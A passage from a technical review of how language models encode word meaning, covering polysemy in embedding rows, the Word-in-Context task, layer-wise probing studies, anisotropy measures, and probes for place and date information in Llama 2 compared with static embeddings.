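There is much less evidence for language models. *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models* (2023) applied sparse coding to GPT-2's embeddings, using eight times as many directions as the vectors have dimensions. It split the tokens "season" and "physics" into directions and listed the tokens closest to each direction. For "season", each of these lists had a clearer theme than the list of the token's own nearest neighbours, which mixed several meanings. This suggests that GPT-2's embeddings also combine senses, but two hand-picked tokens are weak evidence. The experiment also didn't test whether more frequent senses have larger weights, and that part of the theory seems to be untested on the input vectors of language models.

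It could easily fail there. The transformer blocks can work out the sense of "bank" from context, so its row may only need to identify the word. Error signals also tend to be smaller for uses that the model already predicts well, so a rare sense could affect the row more than its frequency suggests. Tied weights, on the other hand, favour a row that contains every common sense, because the same row has to produce a high score for "bank" both after "She paid the cheque in at the" and after "The boat drifted towards the muddy".

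### How context separates the senses

Inside the blocks, attention can move the vector for "bank" towards one of the word's senses. If attention adds (−3, 3) because a river was mentioned earlier, the toy vector changes from (4, 1) to (1, 4), and its cosine with the river sense rises from 0.24 to 0.97.

Later layers can use context to identify a word's meaning only if the model has already read the words that indicate it. *Fantastic Semantics and Where to Find Them* (Liu, Kong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "the bank of the river" and "the bank to save money". In both phrases only "the" comes before "bank", so a left-to-right model has the same hidden state at "bank" in every layer. It can distinguish the two meanings only at later positions. BERT and RoBERTa don't have this limitation because they also use the words that come after "bank".

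Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, followed ambiguous words through three left-to-right models. They measured the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between a word's hidden states in two sentences that use it in different senses. In Qwen2.5-32B, the median distance was 0.38 in the early layers, 0.63 in the middle and 0.42 in the late layers. GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 3B showed the same rise and fall on a smaller scale. But the next-word predictions they derived from these states grew steadily further apart, so the late fall in distance doesn't mean that the model has lost the distinction between the senses.

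However, the distances may not mainly reflect meaning. One pair of sentences was "The bank of the river was muddy" and "I need to go to the bank to deposit money". The models process "bank" before "river" or "deposit", so any difference at "bank" comes from the words before it. As a control, the researchers reordered the words of a sentence, as in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat", and found much smaller distances. A better control would be two different sentences that use "bank" in the same sense.

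### The Word-in-Context task

*WiC* (Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, 2018) introduced the Word-in-Context task, the standard test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Each item is a pair of sentences containing the same noun or verb. The bed of a river and a bed for sleeping count as different, while the air in "air pollution" and the air from an open window count as the same. Half of the 1,400 test items have the answer "same". People agreed with the official answers 80 percent of the time.

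To test a layer, researchers can calculate the cosine between the word's two vectors and answer "same" if it exceeds a threshold. If the word has the same form in both sentences, its two input vectors are identical and their cosine is always 1. The test then gives the same answer for every item and gets half of them right. In BERT, the position vectors slightly change the cosine at layer 0, but the change is unrelated to meaning. Some items pair different forms, such as "justify" and "justifies", which have different input vectors, but the cosine between those vectors is also fixed and doesn't depend on how the two sentences use the verb.

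A chance score at layer 0 therefore follows from how the lookup works, and doesn't show that a row lacks information about senses. The toy vector (4, 1) contains both senses of "bank" but would also score 50 percent.

### Which layers separate the senses best

Liu and colleagues ran this test on every layer of a 32-layer Llama 2 model and on BERT-large, which has 24 layers:

| Vector | Best layer | Accuracy (%) |
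|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, plain sentence | 11 | 63.6 |
| Llama 2, second copy of a repeated sentence | 8 | 68.1 |
| Llama 2, end of a prompt asking what the word means | 21 | 72.7 |
| BERT-large, plain sentence | 22 | 71.0 |

Repeating the sentence helps because the second copy of the word comes after the entire first copy of the sentence. Liu and colleagues conclude that Llama 2 represents the current word in its lower layers and uses the higher ones to predict the next word. BERT was trained to fill in missing words, so its higher layers continue to represent the current word, and it separates senses best near the top.

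These models date from 2023 and 2018, and results from newer ones are less consistent. *Exploring Layer-wise Representations of English and Chinese Homonymy in Pre-trained Language Models* (Ma, Xie and colleagues, 2025) compared 21 models. It measured, as an angle, how much more similar a homonym's hidden states are when the sense is the same than when it differs. The study by Scott and colleagues lacked this control. For English, Llama 3.1 8B separated senses best at layer 6 of 32 and Qwen2.5-7B at layer 8 of 28, which fits the earlier finding. But GPT-2 XL, which also processes text from left to right, did best at the last of its 48 layers, and DeBERTa-v3-large, which processes text in both directions, did best halfway through its layers. For Chinese homonyms, Llama 3.1 8B did best at layer 24. There is no general rule about which layers contain word senses, even within a single model.

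DeBERTa-v3-large had the highest English score, 25.3 degrees, compared with 16.9 for Llama 3.1 8B, a model nearly 20 times its size. Some of this gap probably arises because Llama processes the homonym without using the words that come after it.

Accuracy on the task also depends on where people draw the line between senses. Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues (2026), in *WiC is Not WSD*, prompted six models from the Llama 3, Mistral and DeepSeek families with questions of this kind. Adding a list of the word's possible senses raised average accuracy from 74.9 to 81.0 percent for clearly different senses and from 67.7 to 71.9 percent for finer ones. As the researchers acknowledge, the list also gives the model extra information about the word, so not all of the gain comes from knowing where the lines are. Still, many of the apparent errors were disagreements about those lines. For example, a model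 might treat a social club and a decision-making body as different senses of "club" when the official answer treated them as the same.

### The senses of "break" in RoBERTa

Petersen and Potts trained probes to identify the meaning of the verb "break" from RoBERTa-large's hidden states at that word, using 1,042 sentences labelled by meaning. They included only meanings with at least ten examples and averaged the F1 scores across meanings, so that rare ones counted as much as common ones. The probe scored 0.33 at layer 1, 0.81 at layer 6 and 0.86 at layer 24, the last. With random labels, it scored 0.03.

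They don't report layer 0, where every "break" has the same embedding row and only the position vectors differ, so a probe could hardly do better there than with random labels. One block of attention was therefore enough to add some information about the sense, and after six blocks the probe found most of the sense information it found at any layer.

Many of the probe's mistakes were reasonable. For a sentence about breaking a code of silence, the label was "violate" and the probe predicted "end", but someone who violates such a code also ends it. In another sentence, a story was about to break, and the probe predicted "appear" instead of "reveal". Petersen and Potts think "break" can express several senses at once in sentences like these. A score of 1 would therefore mean that the probe had learned the annotators' choices, which are not always the only correct senses.

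### Word, grammatical class and their combination

"Break" can also be a noun, as in "a coffee break". Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, asked whether a model represents "break" as a verb simply by adding what it knows about "break" to what it knows about verbs. They averaged a word's hidden states over many sentences, separately for each class, and split each average into four parts:

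average for word *i* in class *c* = overall average + word part + class part + combination part

Here is an invented example with a single dimension:

| | Noun | Verb | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| break | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| walk | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Average | 1 | 5 | 3 |

The overall average is 3. The average for "break" is 1 higher and the average for verbs is 2 higher, so addition predicts 3 + 1 + 2 = 6 for "break" as a verb. The actual value is 7, and the remaining 1 is the combination part.

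At layer 0, the noun "break" and the verb "break" have the same row, so the class and combination parts should be almost zero. In six models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, the combination part was below 1 percent of the total for the three parts at layer 0. By the last layer it had grown to 10 to 24 percent for nouns and verbs, and 5 to 9 percent for nouns used as subjects and objects. The word part was still the largest, at 66 percent or more.

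The combination part contains information about whether a word is used as a noun or a verb. After the researchers removed the word part and the direction that all verbs share, a probe could still tell the two uses apart with 94 percent accuracy in Pythia 1.4B, where chance was 50 percent. But this need not reflect anything peculiar to "break" as a verb, because a small combination part often appeared even when they trained small nonlinear networks on an artificial language in which words and classes simply added up.

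Grammatical class is also only a rough guide to sense. "Bank" is a noun in both its money and river senses, so this method can't separate them. It treats the difference between them as part of the variation across contexts.

### How much of a word's meaning the input vector fixes

Two studies give very different impressions of how much the input vector matters in the end. Mickus, Paperno and Constant (2022), in *How to Dissect a Muppet*, showed that a hidden state **e** in BERT is exactly the sum of four terms: the rescaled input, the outputs of attention, the outputs of the feed-forward networks, and constant offsets. They calculated the share of a term **t** as

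(**e** · **t**) / ‖**e**‖²

so that the four shares add up to 1. The input's share is the largest at first but falls to 0.045 at the last layer of BERT-base. Petersen and Potts likewise describe the role of the input embeddings as minor.

Houghton and colleagues, by contrast, found that the word itself accounts for 19 to 38 percent of the variation among hidden states at the last layer. Another 56 to 72 percent is specific to the context, and the class and combination parts make up the rest. The two studies used different models, but they also counted different things. If a feed-forward network adds information about finance whenever it receives the row for "bank", Mickus and colleagues attribute this information to the network, while Houghton and colleagues attribute it to the word. The figure of 0.045 therefore covers only what is left of the row itself and understates the row's influence.

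*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) also found that a word's identity has a lasting effect. In nine models with up to 70 billion parameters, a word's representations in two senses overlapped more than those of two synonyms. In Llama 2 70B, the average overlap was 0.117 for the same word and 0.076 for synonyms. By this measure, the "bank" of a river would typically have more in common with a savings "bank" than with "shore". The study also examined sparse autoencoders, which split hidden states into directions much as sparse coding does for word vectors. In GPT-2, 18 to 32 percent of the active directions in each layer did not distinguish senses of the same word.

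These percentages do not measure meaning alone, because hidden states also contain grammar, position and predictions about the next word. How much of a word's meaning its row can determine also varies from word to word. "Perjury" is nearly always a legal term, so its row could determine almost all of its meaning. The row for "bank" can narrow the meaning down to a few candidates and perhaps favour the most common one. Even the kind of event that "break" describes depends on what is breaking, so it is a better example than "bank" for philosophers who doubt that words have fixed meanings.

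## How word information changes from the input layer to deeper layers

Researchers need different methods to get word vectors from the input layer and from deeper layers. The embedding matrix is a set of stored weights, so a researcher can copy the row for "dog" without running the model. A hidden state exists only while the model is processing a text, so getting a vector for "dog" at layer 10 requires first choosing a text containing the word. This choice can change the results as much as the choice of model.

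### Three ways to extract a word's vector

Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, compared three common extraction methods. Write **h**ₗ(w, s) for the hidden state at word *w* in text *s* after block *l*, where *l* = 0 is the input layer:

| Method | Text | Vector for word *w* |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated | The word alone | **h**ₗ(w, w) |
| Template | t = "What is the meaning of the word *w*?" | **h**ₗ(w, t) |
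| Averaged | 50 sentences s₁ to s₅₀ that contain the word | (1/50) Σ **h**ₗ(w, sᵢ) |

When the tokenizer split a word, they averaged the vectors of its pieces.

In a model with RoPE, **h**₀(w, s) is the word's row of the embedding matrix, regardless of the text. The isolated, template and averaged methods therefore all return that row, since the averaged method takes the mean of 50 identical vectors. BERT adds a position vector, but its average is about the same for every word, and a linear probe can cancel a constant offset.

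Marques, Heitmann and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation*, describe a test that compares uses of words like "current" in articles on electricity, finance and physical geography. Every use of a given word starts from the same vector, apart from position, so if a later layer separates the uses, the difference must come from context.

The three methods agree at layer 0 only if the word is the same token in all three texts. Marques and colleagues warn that many tokenizers represent a word differently at the start of a text, as a GPT tokenizer does with "dictionary". An isolated word has no space before it, so the isolated method may use different embedding rows than the other two.

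### Anisotropy

Cosine similarity is harder to interpret in deeper layers because vectors there tend to crowd into a narrow cone, so even unrelated words have a high cosine similarity. This tendency is called anisotropy. According to *Semantic Entanglement in Vector-Based Retrieval* (2026), Kawin Ethayarajh found strong anisotropy in BERT, ELMo and GPT-2 in 2019. Later studies found that vectors are more evenly spread within local clusters than across the whole space.

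*Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) uses two measures that follow Ethayarajh's work. One is the average cosine of 10,000 random pairs. The other is the mean-norm ratio:

length of the average vector / average length of the vectors

A large component shared by two hidden states can hide the difference between them. For example, the hidden states (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 99/101, or 0.98. Their average is (10, 0), so the mean-norm ratio is 10/10.05, or 0.995. Subtracting the average leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions and have a cosine of −1.

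The two measures are closely related. If all *M* vectors have length 1, the squared length of their average is

‖(1/M) Σ **x**ᵢ‖² = (1/M²) Σ **x**ᵢ · **x**ⱼ

The right-hand side is the average cosine over all pairs, so a mean-norm ratio of 0.6 corresponds to an average cosine of about 0.36.

A low mean-norm ratio doesn't guarantee that the vectors are evenly spread. The vectors (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, 1) and (−10, −1) average to zero, so their ratio is 0. But the first dimension has 100 times the variance of the second and almost completely determines their cosines. *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces* (2025) cites a 2021 finding that a few dominant dimensions can distort cosines in this way. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) therefore adds IsoScore, which uses the covariance matrix to measure how evenly the variance is spread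 across dimensions.

Input tables can be anisotropic too. *Kronecker Embeddings* compares the tables of six models and finds that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has about 60 times as much anisotropy as the next highest. The paper subtracts the average row before calculating cosines. Training also affects anisotropy in deeper layers. In *Learning to Look at the Other Side*, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025) studied Llama models that other researchers had trained further to use the words on both sides of each word. This training alone raised the average cosine between random words in every layer.

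A cosine similarity of 0.6 between two words may be high in one layer and below average in another, so raw cosines can't show whether the words move closer together with depth. Linear probes largely avoid this problem because they can ignore a component that all words share.

### Fifty-eight properties in ten models

Tikhomirova and Wulff used linear probes to compare layers in five encoder models, which process text in both directions, as BERT does, and five decoder models, which process it from left to right. They chose 9,966 English words and 58 properties from a database of behavioural studies. Ten of the properties measure word frequency, and twelve record how quickly or accurately people recognize words or read them aloud. Only about 21 clearly describe meaning, including valence, arousal, concreteness, social relevance, and how strongly people experience something through sight or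 touch. An average over all 58 therefore measures more than word meaning.

They trained a separate probe for each property, model, layer and extraction method. The probes used ridge regression, which chooses weights **a** and a constant *b* to minimize

Σ (yᵢ − **a** · **x**ᵢ − b)² + α ‖**a**‖²

where **x**ᵢ is a word's vector and yᵢ is its value for the property. The second term penalizes large weights, which limits overfitting. Each probe learned from at most 3,200 words, while Gemma 3 27B's vectors have 5,376 dimensions.

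The researchers tested the probes on other words and calculated R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average rating. They then subtracted the R² of probes trained on shuffled ratings to get selectivity. The shuffled probes did worse than predicting the average, with an R² between −0.58 and −0.01, so selectivity is higher than the real R². The table gives selectivity, with R² in brackets, averaged over the 58 properties:

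| Model | Input layer, isolated | Input layer, averaged | Best layer, averaged | Last layer, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.46 (0.33) | 0.72 (0.56) | 0.75 (0.59) | 0.69 (0.54) |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.54 (0.36) | 0.66 (0.50) | 0.69 (0.58) | 0.64 (0.52) |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.39 (0.28) | 0.65 (0.48) | 0.75 (0.59) | 0.65 (0.51) |
| Phi-4 | 0.39 (0.24) | 0.65 (0.49) | 0.74 (0.59) | 0.68 (0.55) |
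| Qwen3-32B | 0.33 (0.25) | 0.60 (0.47) | 0.73 (0.57) | 0.63 (0.52) |
| BERT-large | 0.57 (0.45) | 0.60 (0.46) | 0.64 (0.54) | 0.60 (0.53) |
| BGE-M3 | 0.43 (0.31) | 0.44 (0.30) | 0.62 (0.52) | 0.58 (0.49) |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 0.65 (0.49) | 0.66 (0.50) | 0.71 (0.57) | 0.62 (0.55) |
| Jina-v3 | 0.45 (0.32) | 0.46 (0.32) | 0.64 (0.53) | 0.55 (0.46) |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.32 (0.22) | 0.61 (0.48) | 0.67 (0.56) | 0.61 (0.54) |

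With the averaged method, the input layer's R² is between 81 and 95 percent of the best layer's in eight of the ten models. The exceptions are BGE-M3 and Jina-v3, at about 60 percent. Both are multilingual, so their vocabularies have less room for English words, and their tokenizers probably split more of the words in the test.

### What the isolated method changes

Tikhomirova and Wulff report that providing context raised median selectivity by 0.112 and improved the scores for all 58 properties. They infer that these properties need contextual processing before a linear probe can read them. But some of the largest gaps between the averaged and isolated methods are at the input layer, which has no contextual processing. The averaged method scores 0.12 to 0.29 higher there in all five decoders and RoBERTa, while the gap is at most 0.03 in the other four models.

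The space before a word probably explains this pattern. The tokenizers of BERT, BGE-M3, DeBERTa-v3 and Jina-v3 treat a word at the start of a text like one after a space, while those of the other six models do not. For these six, the isolated method uses the row of a rarer token, or averages the rows of several pieces, instead of using the row of the usual token. Part of the reported benefit of context therefore probably comes from using the right token. Adding a space before each isolated word would be a simple test.

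The isolated method also exaggerates how much the deeper layers contribute. In Mistral Small, selectivity rises from 0.39 at the input to 0.63 at the best layer with isolated words, but only from 0.65 to 0.75 with averaged ones. Much of the larger rise may come from the blocks representing "dog" without a space as the same word as "dog" with one.

Even the smaller rise has several possible causes. The blocks combine the pieces of split words, which helps deeper layers with any word that has no row of its own. The 50 sentences also provide information, so if several mention barking, a hidden state for "dachshund" can reflect this even if the model stored little about dachshunds. Using only single-token words would remove the first cause, and a neutral template would mostly remove the second. The template method did somewhat worse than the averaging method, with a best selectivity of 0.72 against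 0.75 in Mistral Small and 0.63 against 0.73 in Qwen3.

### The last layer

In the study by Tikhomirova and Wulff, selectivity did not peak in the last layer for any combination of model and property. They suggest that the last layers are specialized for predicting tokens, which may make other information harder for a linear probe to read without removing it. Researchers often take word vectors from the last layer. Feng and colleagues did so partly because these vectors have passed through every other layer and so should, in theory, contain the richest information about context.

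Whether the last layer does better than the input layer depends on the measure. With averaged contexts, the input layer equals or beats the last layer in six of the ten models by selectivity, but only in Gemma 3 by R². In BERT-large, for example, selectivity is 0.60 at both layers, while R² is 0.46 at the input layer and 0.53 at the last. The probes trained on shuffled ratings must therefore have scored about −0.14 at the input layer and −0.07 at the last. The input layer matches the last layer on selectivity only because its shuffled probes did worse, which doesn't show that it contains more information about the real ratings. R² is the better guide for this comparison, since all the probes were tested on new words.

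### Which properties come first

The depth at which a property was easiest to read followed a similar order across models. Frequency came early, ahead of concreteness, and emotional properties such as valence came later. Tikhomirova and Wulff located each property by its centre of mass:

centre of mass = Σ (l/L) Δₗ / Σ Δₗ

Here *L* is the number of layers and Δₗ is the selectivity at layer *l* minus the selectivity at the property's worst layer.

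Because the worst score is subtracted first, the centre of mass doesn't measure how much scores change between layers. Suppose a model has four layers, and one property scores 0.70, 0.74, 0.72 and 0.70 while another scores 0.10, 0.50, 0.30 and 0.10. Both have a centre of mass of 0.58, although the first property is almost equally readable in every layer and the second is nearly absent from two. Valence has a later centre of mass than frequency, but it may still be readable in the input layer. With averaged contexts, scores stayed at 80 to 90 percent of their peak through large parts of the network, so the order of the properties may reflect fairly small differences.

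### Synonyms, antonyms and categories

Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, studied relations between words rather than properties of single words. They took 1,000 word pairs from WordNet for each of four relations, and another 1,000 unrelated pairs. The relations were synonymy, antonymy, hypernymy (from "dog" to the more general "animal") and hyponymy (from "dog" to the more specific "beagle"). The researchers put each pair into sentences such as "The word A relates to B", averaged the hidden states across each sentence, and trained a linear probe to classify each pair as one of the four relations or unrelated. No word appeared in both the training and test data.

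The table gives the average accuracy over all layers, with the best layer in brackets. Guessing would score 0.20.

| Relation | Pythia-70M | GPT-2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonymy | 0.46 (0.49) | 0.50 (0.54) | 0.72 (0.74) |
| Antonymy | 0.65 (0.68) | 0.68 (0.73) | 0.91 (0.98) |
| Hypernymy | 0.50 (0.54) | 0.52 (0.56) | 0.66 (0.75) |
| Hyponymy | 0.55 (0.58) | 0.59 (0.64) | 0.80 (0.84) |
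| Unrelated | 0.49 (0.55) | 0.62 (0.68) | 0.86 (0.93) |

Antonymy was the easiest relation in all three models. The researchers describe synonymy as consistently the hardest, but in Llama 3.1 the average for hypernymy is lower.

They also conclude that most of the information is in the middle layers, but the evidence for this is weak. Their centre of mass weights each layer by its full accuracy, without subtracting the worst layer's score, so identical accuracy in every layer would give exactly 0.5, the middle of the network. The best layer usually beats the average by only 0.02 to 0.07, and we would expect such an almost flat profile to give a centre of mass near 0.5. The researchers themselves emphasize that the peaks are broad and their locations uncertain.

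The probes started after the first block, so they don't show how much of this information was already in the input vectors. In a model with RoPE, the method could not detect the direction of a relation at the input layer, because "The word dog relates to animal" and "The word animal relates to dog" contain the same tokens, so their input vectors have the same average. Even the deeper layers represented direction unevenly. When the researchers swapped the words of each pair, turning hyponymy into hypernymy and vice versa, Llama 3.1's accuracy fell from 0.89 to 0.65 for hyponym pairs and from 0.88 to 0.81 for hypernym pairs.

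Diera and Scherp included the embedding layer when they compared cosines across layers. In Pythia, synonyms and antonyms had modestly different cosines at the embedding layer, but not in the middle or last layer. In GPT-2 and Llama 3.1, the cosines of all kinds of pairs became almost identical after the input layer, though a slight difference returned at the end of Llama. A linear probe on Llama's hidden states identified antonyms almost perfectly, even though the cosines alone suggest that the models lose the distinction between synonyms and antonyms with depth. Anisotropy would produce this discrepancy, although the cosine test also differed from the probe test in using no sentences.

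### One average or several prototypes

Two earlier studies of BERT-base reached different conclusions about which layers are best for judging how similar two words are. Vulić, Ponti and colleagues (2020), in *Probing Pretrained Language Models for Lexical Semantics*, averaged each word's hidden states over up to 100 contexts. They tested every layer of BERT models for several languages:

| Task | Input layer | Best layer | Last layer |
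|---|---|---|---|
| English word similarity | 0.503 | 0.513 (layer 1) | 0.390 |
| Finnish word similarity | 0.445 | 0.466 (layer 1) | 0.286 |
| English analogies | 0.220 | 0.293 (layers 2 and 4) | 0.229 |
| English–German translation | 0.310 | 0.400 (layer 3) | 0.287 |
| German–Finnish translation | 0.211 | 0.303 (layer 5) | 0.236 |

The similarity scores are rank correlations between cosines and human ratings. For the translation task, the researchers used 5,000 known translations to learn a linear map between two separately trained models, then tested whether it placed other words close to their translations.

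Every task had its best score between layers 1 and 5. For English similarity, the first block improved on the input layer by only 0.01, while the last layer was much worse than either. Translation gained more from the early blocks. Vulić and colleagues also found that averaging several of the lower layers worked better than any single layer, so the information these tasks need is spread over several layers.

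They also tested relations between words, with random vectors as a control. The random vectors scored 0.473 for English, although guessing among the five equally common classes would score about 0.2. The same words probably occurred in both training and test pairs, so the classifier could memorize them. BERT's vectors scored 0.722, so they clearly helped, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

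Chronis and Erk (2020), in *When is a bishop not like a rook?*, found that much later layers were best for similarity. Instead of one average, they gave each word several vectors. They collected up to 100 sentences per word, used k-means to divide the word's hidden states into *K* clusters, and kept the centroids as prototypes. The similarity of two words was the highest cosine between any prototype of one and any prototype of the other:

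similarity(w, v) = max over *j* and *k* of cos(**p**ⱼ(w), **p**ₖ(v))

For "river" and "stream", this picks the prototypes for the natural feature and leaves out uses such as "gas stream". With five prototypes per word, the correlation with SimLex-999 peaked at 0.608 in layer 8. For relatedness, as between "car" and "gasoline", nine prototypes worked best, and the correlation with MEN peaked at 0.793 in layer 11, the last layer. These layer numbers appear to start from 0, so the two layers would be 9 and 12 in the numbering used above.

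The two studies used the same English model, so their results probably differ mainly because they combined contexts differently. In later layers, a word's hidden states vary more with context, and averaging them mixes its different uses, which puts those layers at a disadvantage. Using several prototypes keeps these uses apart. This helps the later layers but not the input layer, where every occurrence of a word has the same row. Chronis and Erk also used different word pairs from Vulić and colleagues, so the sizes of their correlations aren't directly comparable.

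### How well each layer identifies its token

Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, asked how easily a probe can tell which token a hidden state came from. They studied Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two models trained to produce vectors for whole sentences. For each layer, a probe learned a matrix **W** and a vector **b**, and scored every token *v* by

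cos(**W** **h** + **b**, **e**ᵥ)

where **h** is the hidden state and **e**ᵥ is the token's row in the embedding matrix.

The probes identified tokens most accurately in the earliest layers. Accuracy fell to its lowest around the middle of the network, partly recovered in later layers, and fell again near the end. The method guarantees the high starting point, because at layer 0 the hidden state points in the same direction as the token's own row, so a probe that changes nothing gets every token right. The later recovery is more informative because the method doesn't guarantee it. It also means that the middle layers kept the token's identity in a form that was harder for a linear probe to read.

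To test for meaning, the researchers used triplets of sentences, each containing an original, a paraphrase, and a distractor that shares many words with the original but means something else. A layer passes if the original and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor. For example, the three sentences could be "The dog saw the cat", "The hound spotted the cat" and "The cat saw the dog". Averaging each sentence's token vectors would make the original and the distractor identical at the input layer of a model with RoPE. That layer would therefore fail the test, however similar the rows for "dog" and "hound" are.

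In Llama and Gemma, averaged vectors often performed worse in the middle layers and better later, but even in the upper layers they often failed when only an attribute or a relation had changed. On a broader set of benchmarks, classification, retrieval and sentence similarity also got worse in the middle layers before recovering, while clustering generally improved with depth and reranking hardly changed. Rizwan and colleagues place the dip about 40 to 60 percent of the way through the model, where Oscar Skean and colleagues had found the strongest representations in 2025.

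### Why the studies disagree

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies used different tasks. Rizwan and colleagues found weak performance in the middle layers of their models, while Tikhomirova and Wulff's probes often did best in intermediate layers. Predicting concreteness requires only that words fall roughly in order along one direction. Identifying a token in Llama 3.2 requires telling it apart from about 128,000 others, and judging a paraphrase requires the meaning of a whole sentence. A layer could easily be good for predicting concreteness and poor for the other two tasks.

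Tikhomirova and Wulff found somewhat broader profiles in encoders than in decoders, which more often had a peak in the middle and steeper declines towards both ends. RoBERTa's profile was especially broad and Qwen3's especially peaked. But some decoders had profiles as broad as those of encoders, and individual models differed more from one another than the two families did. Results from BERT-base, which both 2020 studies relied on, may therefore not hold even for other encoders.

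A decoder's representation of a word also draws on less context, because it can't use the words that follow. Feng and colleagues tested five-word sentences and found that Llama's hidden states contained little information about a noun or verb that came later, whereas BERT's represented it well at every position. If a study takes words from the beginning of sentences, a decoder's deeper layers will therefore seem to add little information.

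### Does surface form give way to meaning?

A common account, based largely on 2019 studies of BERT and similar encoders, holds that the first layers of a language model represent the surface features of words, the middle layers represent grammar, and the later layers represent meaning. If this account applied to the meanings of individual words, the input layer should contain little information about them, and they should become easier to read in later layers as surface information fades.

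The first of these expectations does not hold for the input layer. In the study by Vulić and colleagues, cosines from English BERT's input layer match human similarity ratings almost as well as those from the best single layer. In eight of the ten models that Tikhomirova and Wulff tested, the input layer's R² is within 19 percent of the best R². Much of that R² comes from properties other than meaning, so it is weaker evidence than the similarity ratings, but the two results agree.

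Token identity becomes harder to read up to the middle of the network and then easier again, so surface information doesn't fade steadily either. Over much of the same region, whole-sentence vectors stop improving or perform worse, so meaning does not simply replace form. Rizwan and colleagues likewise caution against treating depth as a smooth progression from form to meaning.

Some evidence fits the account that word information shifts away from form in deeper layers. In current input tables, a word's nearest neighbours are mostly spelling variants. In DeepSeek-V3, for example, the five nearest neighbours of "run" are all versions of "run" with different capitals, spaces or punctuation, according to *Kronecker Embeddings*. The same study trained a GPT-2-style model and followed neighbours through its first two blocks. Words with a common stem moved apart, and words that occur in similar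 contexts moved closer together, though the model had only 124 million parameters and little training.

Tikhomirova and Wulff's ordering of properties also fits, since frequency appears before valence in models of very different designs. But frequency is not the surface form of a word. It also correlates with several of the other properties, such as familiarity and the age at which people learn a word, so a property could appear early partly because of its overlap with frequency. To test this, researchers could remove the part of each property's ratings that frequency predicts and then repeat the layer-by-layer comparison.

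## Places, dates and emotions in word vectors alone

A probe on a language model's middle layers can often predict where a city is or when a person lived. The information it uses might already be in the input vectors, or in any word vectors trained on co-occurrence, so the probe's success alone doesn't show that the transformer blocks computed the locations or dates. Researchers can test this by running the same probe on static word embeddings such as GloVe, which give "Cairo" the same vector in every text. A control with shuffled labels can't replace this comparison, because it doesn't show whether the blocks added information beyond what the word vectors contain.

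### The claim that Llama 2 represents space and time

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, asked whether language models learn only "superficial statistics" or coherent representations of the real world. They ran the names of 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures through Llama 2, along with four other datasets, and took the hidden state at the last token of each name. They trained linear probes on these states to predict each place's latitude and longitude and each figure's year of death. On names left out of the probes' training, R² for places was 0.88 in the 7B model and 0.91 in the 70B model, and R² for year of death was 0.79 and 0.84. Scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that these models have "basic ingredients of a world model".

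They also recognized that a linear probe could produce a map even if the hidden states recorded only which country each place is in. If each country had its own direction, the probe could supply the geography itself by weighting each direction by that country's average latitude, which would put every place at the centre of its country.

To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left whole countries out of the probe's training data, one at a time. This raised the average error for the 70B model from 0.07 to 0.16, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The probe tended to put a missing country in the right direction relative to the others but not in the right place. They regard this as weak evidence that the model has learned more than country membership, but acknowledge that it might instead have a hierarchy of larger and smaller regions.

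### Geography in co-occurrence statistics

Researchers had found geography in word statistics long before. In *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, Louwerse and Zwaan (2009) applied latent semantic analysis, an older way of making word vectors from counts, to newspaper text. They measured the similarity between the vectors for the names of the 50 largest US cities, then arranged the names so that similar ones lay close together. The resulting positions correlated with the cities' real longitudes and latitudes. *Spatial representations without spatial computations* (2022) points out that this method gives only relative positions, so north and south or east and west could be swapped. A trained probe avoids this problem because it learns from real coordinates.

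In 2021, Bastien Liétard, Mostafa Abdou and Anders Søgaard found that BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 predicted the coordinates of cities no better than word2vec did. Gurnee and Tegmark objected that the largest of these models had only 345 million parameters, about 1/200 as many as Llama 2 70B, and that earlier studies covered only a few hundred well-known cities. But they did not test word vectors on their own much larger datasets.

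Karkada and colleagues explain why a linear probe can read places and dates from co-occurrence at all. They assume that how often two years or two places appear together depends only on the distance between them. Each principal component of the word vectors then rises and falls like a wave along the timeline or across the map, and the strongest components are the slowest waves. A linear probe can add these waves together to approximate a straight line. In the simplest case, where a scale from −1 to 1 wraps round like a calendar, the sum is

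x = (2/π) [sin(πx) − ½ sin(2πx) + ⅓ sin(3πx) − …]

The first wave accounts for 61 percent of the variation in x, and the first three together account for 83 percent, so a few waves are enough to approximate x well.

The researchers found these patterns in word vectors trained on Wikipedia, and a linear probe could recover the years 1900 to 2020 from them. The waves had kinks at the two World Wars, which the researchers attribute to the many articles about the wars. The vectors thus reflect what people write about each year, so their spacing only approximately matches the even spacing of a calendar.

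### The same probes on static vectors

Barenholtz repeated the analysis of places and historical figures with static word embeddings, using the original names, the same division into training and test data, and the same kind of probe. For a name with several words, Barenholtz averaged the word vectors. The study also includes layer 0 of Llama 2 7B and Pythia 2.8B, since Gurnee and Tegmark had started from layer 1. The table gives R² on the same test items for every method:

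| Vector | Latitude | Longitude | Year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over the name | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Word2vec, averaged over the name | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Llama 2 7B, layer 0, last token only | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
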